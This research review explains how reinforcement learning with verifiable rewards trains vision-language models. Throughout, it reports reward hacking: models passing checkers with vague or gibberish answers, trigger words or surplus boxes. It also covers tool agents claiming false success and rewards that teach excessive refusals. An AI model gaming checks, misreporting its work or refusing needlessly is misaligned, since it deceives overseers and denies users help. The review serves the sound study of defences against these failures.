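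STEP3-VL used GPT-OSS-120B to verify each question four times and kept only those on which all four checks agreed. It then sampled 24 responses to each remaining question and kept the questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. It used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for training, an older algorithm that estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of using the group's average. The same kinds of checks work with either algorithm.

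Developers also try to remove questions that reward guessing. The GLM developers turned multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank ones, and Meng and colleagues trained only on fill-in-the-blank problems.

Well-chosen questions can also correct a model's false assumptions. In a later stage of training, the Qwen3-VL developers included unusual counting problems and hard-to-read clocks because earlier training had left the model with strong but mistaken expectations. For example, a model asked to count the legs of a five-legged dog in a picture would be penalized for answering "four" from general knowledge.

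### How they combine verifiable and preference rewards

No recent laboratory report in this group relies on exact checks alone. STEP3-VL's training began with 600 rounds of verifiable rewards on tasks with checkable answers, followed by 300 rounds on open-ended requests, where a reward model compared each response with one from a stronger model. To discourage reward hacking, the developers set the reward to zero for made-up references or links and reduced it for unjustified certainty or answering in the wrong language. The final 500 rounds returned to verifiable rewards and taught the model to combine several attempts at a problem.

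Qwen3-VL's training also began with reasoning tasks that rules or code could check. A second stage covered a wider range of tasks, from image captions to document reading. It used rules to check requirements such as format. For responses that rules couldn't assess, judges with a reference answer scored several qualities.

*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) reports that Nvidia trained the model of that name on preference data before using reinforcement learning on text, images and mixed media. For the visual preference data, the developers sampled responses from a model and labelled them as good or bad according to whether the outcome was correct, rather than relying on annotators' tastes.

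Models that carry out tasks with tools need a different check, because a model may report success when it has failed. For long tasks of this kind, *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) bases the reward on what the model's actions achieved rather than on its claim to have finished. The training also rewards natural replies to spoken questions and a stable personality over long conversations, neither of which has a reference answer.

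Rewarding correct outcomes may not be enough to teach a model to use tools well. While training Qwen3-VL to inspect images with tools, its developers rewarded correct answers and coherent reasoning, but the model learned to make a single tool call however many the task required. They then added a reward for making about as many calls as a judge had estimated the task would need. This encourages the model to explore, but the number of calls is also a proxy, and the model could in principle reach the target with pointless calls.

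### Which problem this solves, and what remains

Verifiable rewards make it practical to score millions of new responses during training. In its first 600 rounds, STEP3-VL produced 16 responses to each of 512 questions per round, or about 4.9 million in total. MM-RLHF's annotators spent about two minutes on each long response. At that pace, one person working full time would need 82 years to score them all by hand.

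Each question needs only one reference answer, which can be used to check every response the policy generates, so additional responses require no additional human work. Wu and colleagues point out that developers also don't need to collect preference pairs or train a reward model for these tasks. If a rule compares the answers, no judge model is needed. If a language model compares them, it has to run for each response, but it needs no human labels for those responses.

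Someone still has to supply the correct answers. Meng and colleagues took their 15,616 problems, with answers, from Chinese textbooks and examination papers and then verified them. Developers can also generate some answers automatically, but many useful questions have no ready answer key.

Mistakes in an answer key can do disproportionate harm. If 15 of 16 responses are right and one makes the same mistake as the key, GRPO strongly reinforces the wrong response.

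Many other tasks have no single correct answer. Two people can describe the same photo well without sharing a sentence, and an exact comparison would mark one of them wrong. The GLM developers looked for tasks with clear answers within each subject. Their example for video is finding when an event happens, which is easy to check, unlike a description of the whole video. This makes the reward more reliable, but a model that can find the right moment may still describe the video badly. Developers still need human preferences or an AI judge to score the description.

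## How do models fool an answer checker?

A response fools an answer checker when it earns the reward for a correct answer without giving one. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* describes two cases from pilot runs. After more than 500 training iterations, the model answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a physics question with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some of the language models scoring the answers accepted these responses.

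A lenient language model may accept a vague answer because it doesn't contradict the reference. If the reference answer is 7, the model may accept "a correct number between 0 and 10" as well as "7". The vague phrase also works for any other counting question with a small answer, so the policy can earn the reward without counting.

Strict answer markers make the final answer easier to find, but a model can still put a vague phrase between them instead of a number. To reject vague answers, the checker has to compare answers more strictly, for instance by requiring a count to be a single number.

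The GLM developers recommend writing unit tests for each verifier, based on the kinds of answer the policy produces in that domain. If the reference answer is 7, for example, a test could require the verifier to accept "7" and "seven" but reject "8", "between 0 and 10" and an empty answer. Unit tests only cover tricks that somebody has seen or imagined, so developers need to add more tests as the policy changes.

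### One weak verifier in a mixed run

In another run, the GLM developers trained one model on several kinds of task at once. They had carefully tuned the verifier for science and mathematics, but not the verifiers for general questions about single images and about several images. On single-image questions, the model adjusted its responses to earn more reward without becoming more accurate. On multi-image questions, it learned shortcuts that repeatedly fooled the verifier.

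The damage spread to the tasks with reliable verifiers. After step 150, the science reward stopped rising, and scores dropped sharply on MMMU, MathVista and AI2D, which test science, mathematics and the reading of diagrams. No experiment isolated the cause, but training on every task updates the same weights, so behavior rewarded by a weak verifier can carry over to other questions.

To address this, the developers use a separate, tested verifier for each domain and run a small training experiment in each domain before mixing them. These experiments may expose a weak verifier, but a short run could miss a trick that takes 500 iterations to appear.

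### A detection score that ignored extra boxes

A check that doesn't use a language model can also fail. In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to draw boxes around objects that matched written descriptions. Each prompt also included one to three descriptions from other examples, to teach the model not to draw boxes for objects that weren't there. The reward was mean average precision (mAP), computed with the standard evaluation code for COCO, a widely used detection benchmark.

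That code leaves out any category with no correct box in the image. If the prompt asks for dogs, cats and umbrellas but the photo shows only dogs, boxes labelled "cat" or "umbrella" don't lower the score. The policy could only gain by drawing boxes for everything on the list. The policy also drew the same boxes repeatedly and still received a fairly high reward.

Shen and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the score by a length term:

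r = min(1, N_correct / N_drawn) × mAP

N_correct is the number of boxes in the reference answer, and N_drawn is the number the policy drew. Suppose the photo shows two dogs, and the policy draws a perfect box around each but adds six boxes for cats and umbrellas that aren't there. The original reward is 1, while the new one is 2/8 × 1 = 0.25. Drawing only the two correct boxes earns 1 under both rewards.

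The table shows results before training and after training with each reward. Precision is the share of drawn boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of objects found. OVDEval is a harder detection benchmark.

| Measure | Before training | mAP reward | mAP with length term |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP on part of COCO | 14.2 | 11.8 | 21.1 |
| Precision on part of COCO | 56.1 | 46.0 | 67.3 |
| Recall on part of COCO | 33.8 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
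| Overall score on OVDEval | 25.5 | 21.7 | 31.0 |

Training on the original reward made the model worse on all four measures. The benchmark revealed the problem because it prompted the model for all 80 COCO categories and scored every one.

The length term can make a model too cautious, since adding an uncertain box may now lower the reward. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained with this term, precision rose by 16.8 points but recall by only 1.1.

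### False acceptances and false rejections

A checker that returns only 1 or 0 can make two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance gives 1 to a wrong answer, and a false rejection gives 0 to a correct one. Let a be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and b the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the gap between them is

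(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, correct answers get an average reward of 0.90 and wrong ones get 0.05, a gap of 0.85. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that under GRPO, the average advantages of correct and wrong answers differ by this gap divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. When half the answers are correct, the difference is about 1.70, compared with 2 for a perfect checker. If the gap is zero, the policy learns nothing from the reward, and if it is negative, the policy becomes more likely to give wrong answers.

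This analysis assumes that errors are random, meaning that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that models can tolerate many such errors. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30%.

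False acceptances seem to do more harm than false rejections. In a programming experiment with a gap of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the checker's errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. It scored 20.8 when the checker made no errors.

Lucky guesses have much the same effect as false acceptances, although the checker has made no mistake. On a question with four options, a random guess earns 0.25 on average, so the gap between solving the problem and guessing is at most 0.75. In a group of 16 random guesses, there is a 99% chance that at least one is right. This is why the GLM developers turn multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank ones. (A correct answer reached without looking at the image is a separate problem, because it can occur in either format.)

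Answer options can help a model in other ways. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, tested models on altered benchmarks. On MathVista, where the changes included turning multiple-choice questions into open ones, an untrained 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 68.4% to 21.4%. Random guessing can't explain a drop that large. The options may also have given hints, and the checker may have rejected some correct answers in unexpected forms. Fill-in questions can cause the same checking errors during training, since free answers can take many more forms than a letter.

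### Why an average error rate can mislead

Like an AI judge, a checker can make mistakes that the policy learns to trigger. With the error rates above, a model that answers correctly 40% of the time earns

0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39

If a checker accepts every answer that contains a certain phrase, the phrase earns a reward of 1.0 on every question, so training makes the model use it more often. A reward based only on certain keywords is the extreme case. A test of the checker before training could easily miss this, because if one wrong answer in a thousand contains the phrase, the measured false acceptance rate rises only from 5.0% to 5.1%.

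In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors of this kind in an otherwise perfect checker. They trained two small text models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the checker accepted any response that contained "Certainly", the model began its responses with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly. Its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write Python-like code followed by made-up output.

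The result depended largely on how often the rewarded behaviour appeared before training and whether it went together with correct answers. A model can start with "Certainly" and still solve the sum, but a model that invents a program's output does so instead of calculating.

Accepting answers close to the correct value also caused problems. The share of wrong answers the checker accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the reward, so the model had little left to learn from. Results were worse when the checker accepted errors on only one side of the correct value, even though it wrongly accepted fewer answers at the start. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this one-sided tolerance pushed the model to over- or underestimate. They used tolerances of 10% and 100%, so the 5% tolerance in some chart checks may do less harm.

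False rejections were usually less damaging, because a policy can learn to avoid them. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to repeat English words, which made the language detector misidentify the language. Both models learned more slowly but still improved.

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty checker with the perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker every tenth step prevented most of the loss when accuracy would otherwise have levelled off, but they had to use it every second step to prevent a collapse. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the rewarded pattern and combined it with correct reasoning.

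### When false acceptances do little harm

Repeated false acceptances don't always lead to a collapse. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming tasks with about three tests each, and a second copy on the same tasks with about 105 different tests each. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, and nearly half of the programs they wrongly accepted had real bugs. Yet the two copies' final scores on new tasks differed by only 0.20 points.

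The share of false acceptances didn't grow during the 400 training steps. One likely reason is that a wrong program written to pass one task's tests is useless for the next task, unlike a phrase that fools the checker on every task. The models were small and the runs short, so the result doesn't rule out exploitation by stronger models or in longer training.

Zhang also developed an audit that takes little compute. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. These counts closely predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Developers could repair the tests for those tasks first, although the audit can't predict how much harm the errors will do.

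*Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) reports a similar result in a multimodal task, where a model must click on the right part of a screen. The usual reward checks whether the click falls inside a labelled box, but a click outside the box can still have the intended effect. Rewarding the click's effect instead changed average accuracy by at most 0.23 points on four test sets, apparently because the errors of the box check averaged out.

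### Rules reject too much, and models accept too much

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rule-based verifiers with language models on mathematics problems in text. About 99% of the answers the rule-based verifiers accepted were correct. But the three rule-based verifiers tested accepted only 86–93% of correct answers on average, and 35–58% on general science questions. One rejected "45°" because the reference answer was "π/4". The verifiers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, because those models solved harder problems whose answers can take more forms.

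Rules can also accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a program that accepts an answer off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more.

Language models are better than rule-based checkers at recognizing answers written in unusual forms, but they tend to accept too many wrong answers. On one mathematics test in the survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The reward gap between correct and wrong answers was therefore about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model.

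Huang and colleagues combined the two by using a language model to recheck only the answers that the rules rejected. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with different versions of this hybrid. The table shows the best score from each run. The first two columns are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, each after training on a different problem set. The third is for GPQA-Diamond, a science test, after training on general science questions.

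| Verifier | Mathematics, DeepscaleR | Mathematics, Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules and the same model after fine-tuning | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rules and general-verifier, another fine-tuned model | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The off-the-shelf model raised the score by 2.3 points over rules alone and made training take 25.7% longer. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned it to judge answers, which made it a worse source of reward even though its judgments improved. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of those it accepted were correct.

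After about 450 iterations on DeepscaleR, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier suddenly rose. The policy's true accuracy later fell steeply, and training collapsed. The policy had learned to submit a single character such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish, which the verifier accepted as correct. The table gives the best score from each run, so it doesn't show the full collapse.

The researchers detected the problem by having a stronger scorer, GPT-4o, judge the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. A growing gap between GPT-4o's rewards and the training rewards was the warning sign. An audit of this size is practical because each training iteration already produced over 8,000 responses. But GPT-4o can be fooled too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which it accepted 14.6% of responses that contained only a symbol or a generic opening phrase.

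Huang and colleagues also tested verifiers with 13 kinds of fake answer. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 35.0% of those that opened misleadingly, for example by claiming to be correct, up from 21.7% before fine-tuning. The off-the-shelf version accepted 23.6% of fake answers made of empty symbols. Training with it still produced no hacking, perhaps because the policy was too weak to exploit it, so a run without hacking doesn't prove that a verifier is secure.

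The most resistant verifier was xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. It accepted at most 1.1% of each of the six main kinds of fake answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a fake answer more chances to influence the verdict. When they used xVerify-3B in training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and they saw no collapse. They did this in a single run on mathematics, and did not test whether the advantage holds for answers about images.

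### When bad format counts as a wrong answer

Requiring strict answer markers also causes false rejections. A typical checker multiplies a format score by a content score, so a correct answer without the markers gets the same 0 as a wrong answer. Tang and colleagues argue that this encourages a model to learn the format of the training prompts at the expense of understanding the image.

The problem is largest when many responses have the wrong format. Suppose half of all answers are correct, whatever their format. According to a formula in the paper, correctness then accounts for 67% of the variation in reward if half the responses follow the format, and 95% if 95% of them do. This supports the GLM developers' advice to teach the format before reinforcement learning.

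Tang and colleagues instead use a reward with three levels: +1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong one in the right format, and −1 if the checker finds no answer in the required place. The table shows what happens to a group of four responses under GRPO's usual formula.

| Response | Usual reward | Advantage | Three-level reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 1 | +1.73 | +1 | +1.51 |
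| Correct, wrong format | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, right format | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong, wrong format | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

The new reward separates format errors from wrong answers, but in this group it also reinforces a wrong answer for being in the right format. It still gives the same score to the two responses in the wrong format. The full method therefore adds a second score from a language model that compares the meaning of the response with the reference, regardless of format.

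Tang and colleagues combined these rewards with five different prompt templates and small artificial changes to the instructions. They then tested a 7-billion-parameter model on MathVista with the original and reworded instructions. After ordinary GRPO training, the rewording lowered accuracy from 70.1% to 65.7%. After training with the full method, accuracy was 68.6% on the original instructions and 68.9% on the reworded ones.

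The new three-level reward may account for little of the improvement. Across three sets of exam questions, rewording lowered the ordinary GRPO model's score by 2.3 points on average. Training with five templates and the usual reward reduced the drop to about 0.6 points, while with the full method the score rose by 0.6. Tang and colleagues treat differences below 1.5 points as inconclusive, and they didn't test the three-level reward without the other changes.

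## Which training choices make reward hacking worse or better?

The damage caused by a flawed reward depends partly on the rest of the training setup. Yao and colleagues varied the reward, data, algorithm and model size in controlled experiments. They trained versions of Qwen3-VL with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Most of the experiments used safety questions, in which a user makes a request about an image and the model must answer or refuse.

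A larger Qwen model labelled each example benign, risky or ambiguous and wrote a reference response. The reference is a normal answer for benign examples, a short refusal for risky ones, and an answer with a brief safety note for ambiguous ones. The standard training set, which the paper calls clean, has 415 benign and 234 risky examples. Another set of 906 examples includes 260 ambiguous ones. Every model first went through supervised fine-tuning, and the result was the baseline. Reinforcement learning then used GRPO with eight responses per prompt and a KL penalty.

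### A reward that favours refusing

Yao and colleagues wrote three rewards, R1 to R3, each using more information than the last. R1 uses the example's label and identifies refusals by searching the response for phrases such as "I cannot". R2 changes the scores and also compares the response with the reference. The table shows the scores for refusing and answering.

| Label | R1, refuse | R1, answer | R2, refuse | R2, answer |
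|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

Suppose the image is ambiguous and two of the eight responses refuse. Under R1, the refusals receive +2.0 and the answers +0.5. Ignoring small terms for length and repetition, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation about 0.65, so the refusals get an advantage of +1.73 and the answers −0.58. The policy becomes more likely to refuse, whatever the image shows.

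R2 reverses this preference. It halves the scores in the table and adds 3√c, where c is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the response. A refusal that contains 4% of those words scores −0.1 + 0.6 = 0.5, while an answer that contains 25% of them scores 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. With two refusals and six answers, the refusals get −1.73 and the answers +0.58.

R1 also has a weakness on benign images, even though it correctly scores answers higher there. Once all eight responses are answers, their rewards differ only in the side terms, mainly a penalty of 0.01 per word. If four responses have 50 words and four have 100, their rewards differ by 0.5, which GRPO converts to advantages of +1 and −1. R1 therefore favours short answers, and none of its terms depends on correctness.

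### How the study measures hacking

The hacking rate is the share of the trained model's responses that the evaluator, Qwen3-VL-235B, labels as hacking. This much larger model is given the image, the request, the label and the reference. Its instructions describe hacking as unnecessary refusals, generic answers and other responses that look safe but don't help. They don't mention answering a risky request, so the rate mostly measures excessive caution. In a separate comparison that covers both excessive caution and answering risky requests, the evaluator scores the baseline's response and the trained model's response from 0 to 10.

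The rate of newly rewarded failures is the hacking rate among test examples on which the trained model earns more training reward than the baseline:

P(hacking | r(y_trained) > r(y_baseline))

Suppose the evaluator finds hacking in 80 of 320 responses, or 25%. If the reward rose on 150 of these responses and 60 of the 150 are hacks, the rate of newly rewarded failures is 40%. The reward then rose disproportionately often on hacked responses.

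Yao and colleagues found this pattern under both R1 and R2, in their smallest and largest models, and concluded that reinforcement learning creates new failures. The measure doesn't quite prove that, because it doesn't account for whether the baseline's response to the same request was already a hack. The 0-to-10 scores are better evidence. After training with R1, the 2-billion-parameter model averaged 0.98 points below its baseline.

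### Larger models and better rewards

The table shows the hacking rate in percent for each model size. The R3 figures are for a version that checks visual evidence by keyword.

| Reward and data | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, clean | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| R2, clean | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| R2, with ambiguous examples | 30.6 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 15.8 |
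| R3, clean | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Larger models hacked less, although under R1 going from 8 to 32 billion parameters barely helped. Even the largest model did worse than its baseline on 54.9% of the test examples after training with R1, compared with 26.4% after training with R2. R2 raised the average quality score at every size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points.

The clean test set has 320 examples, so a hacking rate near 25% has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The 17.1-point drop from R1 to R2 in the smallest model is too large to be chance. The 4.6-point drop in the 8-billion-parameter model could be chance, since it is only about 1.6 standard errors if the two sets of responses are independent.

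The evaluator may also be biased towards R2, because it belongs to the same model family as the policies and compares each response with the kind of reference that R2 rewards responses for resembling. Some of the improvement could therefore come from wording that makes the evaluator more likely to judge an answer as good. Yao and colleagues used a model because they had thousands of responses to evaluate, and they acknowledge that the rates may reflect its biases.

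Adding ambiguous examples to the training set raised the hacking rate under R1 from 42.6% to 48.1% in the smallest model and from 33.2% to 39.3% in the second smallest. Yao and colleagues attribute the rise to the reward, which they say is most likely to conflict with the true objective when the right decision is unclear. This fits R1, which favours refusing, but the hacking rate also rose by 3.3 to 5.1 points under R2, which favours answering ambiguous requests. The researchers also added ambiguous examples to the test set, so the rates may have risen simply because the evaluator finds more fault with responses to unclear cases.

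Larger models don't always exploit a reward less. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained text models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier to check each response against a list of criteria. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by GPT-4o-mini that three stronger models unanimously rejected. This share started near 39% and rose by about 25 points at all three sizes. Using a better verifier made much more difference. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share for the 7-billion-parameter model stayed between 15% and 21%.

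These findings are compatible with those of Yao and colleagues. A larger model may start with better responses, which lowers its overall hacking rate, and still learn just as readily to give responses that its verifier wrongly accepts.

### Checking visual evidence by keyword

R3 keeps the terms of R2 and adds a check on visual evidence. A Qwen model listed what each training image shows, averaging 19 items per image. The reward includes a bonus of up to 0.75 for mentioning listed items and a penalty of up to 1.6 for content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference.

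A policy can earn the bonus by naming objects without using them to answer the question. The penalty can also apply to true statements. If the list and the reference both use "dog", a response that correctly uses "terrier" loses reward.

At all four sizes, the hacking rate was 2.2 to 3.4 points higher under R3 than under R2, though each difference is within sampling error. If the two rewards were equally good, R3 would still do worse at all four sizes about one time in 16, or more often because the models answered the same test questions. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that keyword checks increase reward hacking.

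Yao and colleagues also replaced the keyword check with an AI judge, on chart questions. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% without the evidence check to 8.5% with it. They conclude that visual evidence helps only when the verifier is reliable. This is plausible, but the task changed along with the verifier, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Qwen3-VL-235B was also both the training judge and the study's evaluator, so the policy may have learned to satisfy that particular model. A fairer test would use both verifiers on the same questions, with an independent evaluator.

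### Why the ranking of algorithms depends on the reward

Yao and colleagues compared algorithms using an extreme reward they designed, under which the highest-scoring policy refuses every request. The exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" scores +5. Other responses score +1 if they contain "sorry" or "cannot" and −1 if they don't, and responses over 15 words receive a deduction.

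They compared GRPO with two related algorithms, RLOO and DAPO. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group and, in its usual form, doesn't divide the difference by the standard deviation. DAPO gives probabilities more room to rise than to fall in each update. In its full form, it also skips groups in which every response earns the same reward.

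The hacking rate was 48–53% with GRPO and 67–68% with RLOO in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. With DAPO, it fell from 67.2% in the smallest model to 45.5% in the 8-billion-parameter one, the lowest of the three algorithms at that size. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when developers doubt their reward and advise against RLOO.

GRPO may be more cautious than RLOO when rewards have a wide range, but not for ordinary right-or-wrong checks. If one response in a group of eight is a refusal that earns +5 and the others earn −1, the refusal's advantage is 2.65 under GRPO and 6 under RLOO, so RLOO pushes much harder towards the refusal, relative to the KL penalty. If one response is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, its advantage is still 2.65 under GRPO but only 1 under RLOO.

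Most of the difference between GRPO's and RLOO's advantages comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Without that step, GRPO's advantage for the +5 response would be 5.25, close to RLOO's 6. This may be why *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, predicts that RLOO's baseline will have only a modest effect.

GRPO was also the slowest to raise the reward in the 2-billion-parameter model. When the best-scoring policy refuses everything, a slower algorithm will look safer after the same amount of training. Comparing the algorithms at equal reward would show whether GRPO is less prone to hacking or just takes longer to learn that policy.

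Experiments with text models also point the other way. In *ProRetrieval* (2026), a model learned to write search programs for an online shop. GRPO and DAPO reached almost the same peak score, 0.809 and 0.808, but GRPO's score began to fall after step 550 as the model found useless programs that still earned reward. DAPO stayed stable, and both methods were stable on a similar task with emails. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that when the KL penalty was weak, GRPO drifted towards very short answers, sometimes without any reasoning. The paper attributes this to GRPO averaging the loss within each response, which DAPO avoids.

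### Mistakes that work on many prompts

A refusal template can spread easily because the same words earn reward on many prompts. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this effect in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a tiny text model that multiplied single digits. Their verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each of 64 problems. They kept this error rate fixed and varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

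Before training, about 13% of the model's rewarded responses were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16%, and true accuracy was 84.0%. The 16% figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 5 points.

This happens because one set of weights produces the answers to all the problems. If a wrong answer counts as correct on only one problem, training on the other 63 makes it less likely on every problem, which doesn't happen when it counts as correct on all of them. When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, the effect disappeared.

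Tripling the learning rate also increased the average rise in the universally accepted mistake from about 3 points to 60. In another test, two repairs to the verifier that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. It therefore makes sense to first fix the verifier's acceptance of mistakes that the model already makes on many prompts.

Some of these effects may be predictable. Before the real training starts, *SimHack* (2026) simulates how hacking will develop. Its predictions of when hacking would begin remained accurate across changes in model size, the number of sampled responses, the learning rate and the order of the prompts.

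### Acting before a shortcut forms

Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, tested the timing of a countermeasure on a multimodal model. Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B on video questions and measured how often the model gave the same answer after the frames were shuffled. The test questions were about the order of events, so a model that relied on that order should often change its answer. The share of unchanged answers was already 75–78% early in training. It jumped to about 91% between steps 16 and 24 in two runs with different random seeds.

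The countermeasure subtracts a penalty λ from the reward for a correct answer that stays the same after the shuffling. The share of unchanged answers settled at 67% with λ = 1 and at 48% with λ = 2. The penalty was much more effective when it began early. Fifty steps with λ = 1 lowered the share to 60% if they began before the jump, but the share stayed between 78% and 88% if they began well after it.

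The penalty lowered accuracy from 82% to 61% with λ = 1 and to 55% with λ = 2. Xu suggests that the shortcut had inflated the original accuracy. The reward formula could also explain the drop. A correct answer in the right format earns 1.0 and a wrong one earns 0.1. With λ = 1, a correct answer that survives shuffling earns 0, so training favours a wrong answer over it. A penalty below 0.9 would avoid this, but Xu tested only 1 and 2.

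### Reward errors that do no harm

Some reward errors need no countermeasure. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed which errors slow or reverse progress under policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO. Overrating a bad response usually does no harm if its reward is still below the policy's average, because training still makes the response less likely. Errors on responses the policy almost never produces are also harmless for a while. This guarantee weakens quickly as training gets longer, which fits the late appearance of some exploits.

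R1's error on ambiguous images fails this test. The refusals in the example above scored 2.0, well above the group's average of 0.875. If R1 had given them 0.3, that might still have been too high, but it would have been below the new average of 0.45, so training would have discouraged refusing.

An error in the reward can even help the policy find the best response. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the mediocre response is much more common at first, the policy can settle on it and take a very long time to find the best one. Mistakenly giving the mediocre response a reward of −1 prevents this.

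Shang and colleagues tested this idea on a text model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to follow two instructions at once. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at first, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. Suppose six responses in a group of eight follow the easy instruction and none follows the hard one. With partial credit, those six get an advantage of +0.58. With the all-or-nothing reward, all eight score 0, so the model learns nothing from the group and has to wait until a response happens to follow both. Partial credit worked well when the instructions were about equally easy, and sometimes when they weren't.

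They also used the theory to improve the usual accuracy test for reward models. Their version ignores a wrong ranking if the reward model scores the rejected responses below the policy's average. It usually predicted the results of training better than the standard test did, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

### Avoiding narrow peaks in the reward

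A KL penalty can slow learning, as it did with image generators, and Yao and colleagues observed high hacking rates with one in place. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose an alternative. They assume that similar responses usually have similar true quality. If a small change, such as an extra pair of brackets, makes the score jump, the score is probably wrong. Their method steers the policy away from such narrow peaks by maximizing

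average reward − γ‖∇J‖²

where ∇J is the gradient of the average reward with respect to the model's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it and computes the gradient again. In one experiment, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small beside the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

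The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of text-only school math problems. The policies had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters. Some runs used a rule to check the answers, and others used a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the correct answer.

| Training | Rule, 0.5 billion | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
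| Neither penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The penalties helped most with the judge. Without either penalty, the policy learned to exploit the judge with excess brackets and invented formatting tags, and the larger model's accuracy collapsed to 1.9%. The gradient grew as this hacking began, so developers could also monitor its size as a warning sign.

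Ackermann and colleagues tested only text models, with at most 3 billion parameters in these experiments. They also warn that gradient regularization may favour responses that a reward consistently overrates, since consistent errors create no narrow peak. The method might not help with R1, which may be such a reward because it gives +2.0 to almost any refusal of an ambiguous request, whatever the wording.

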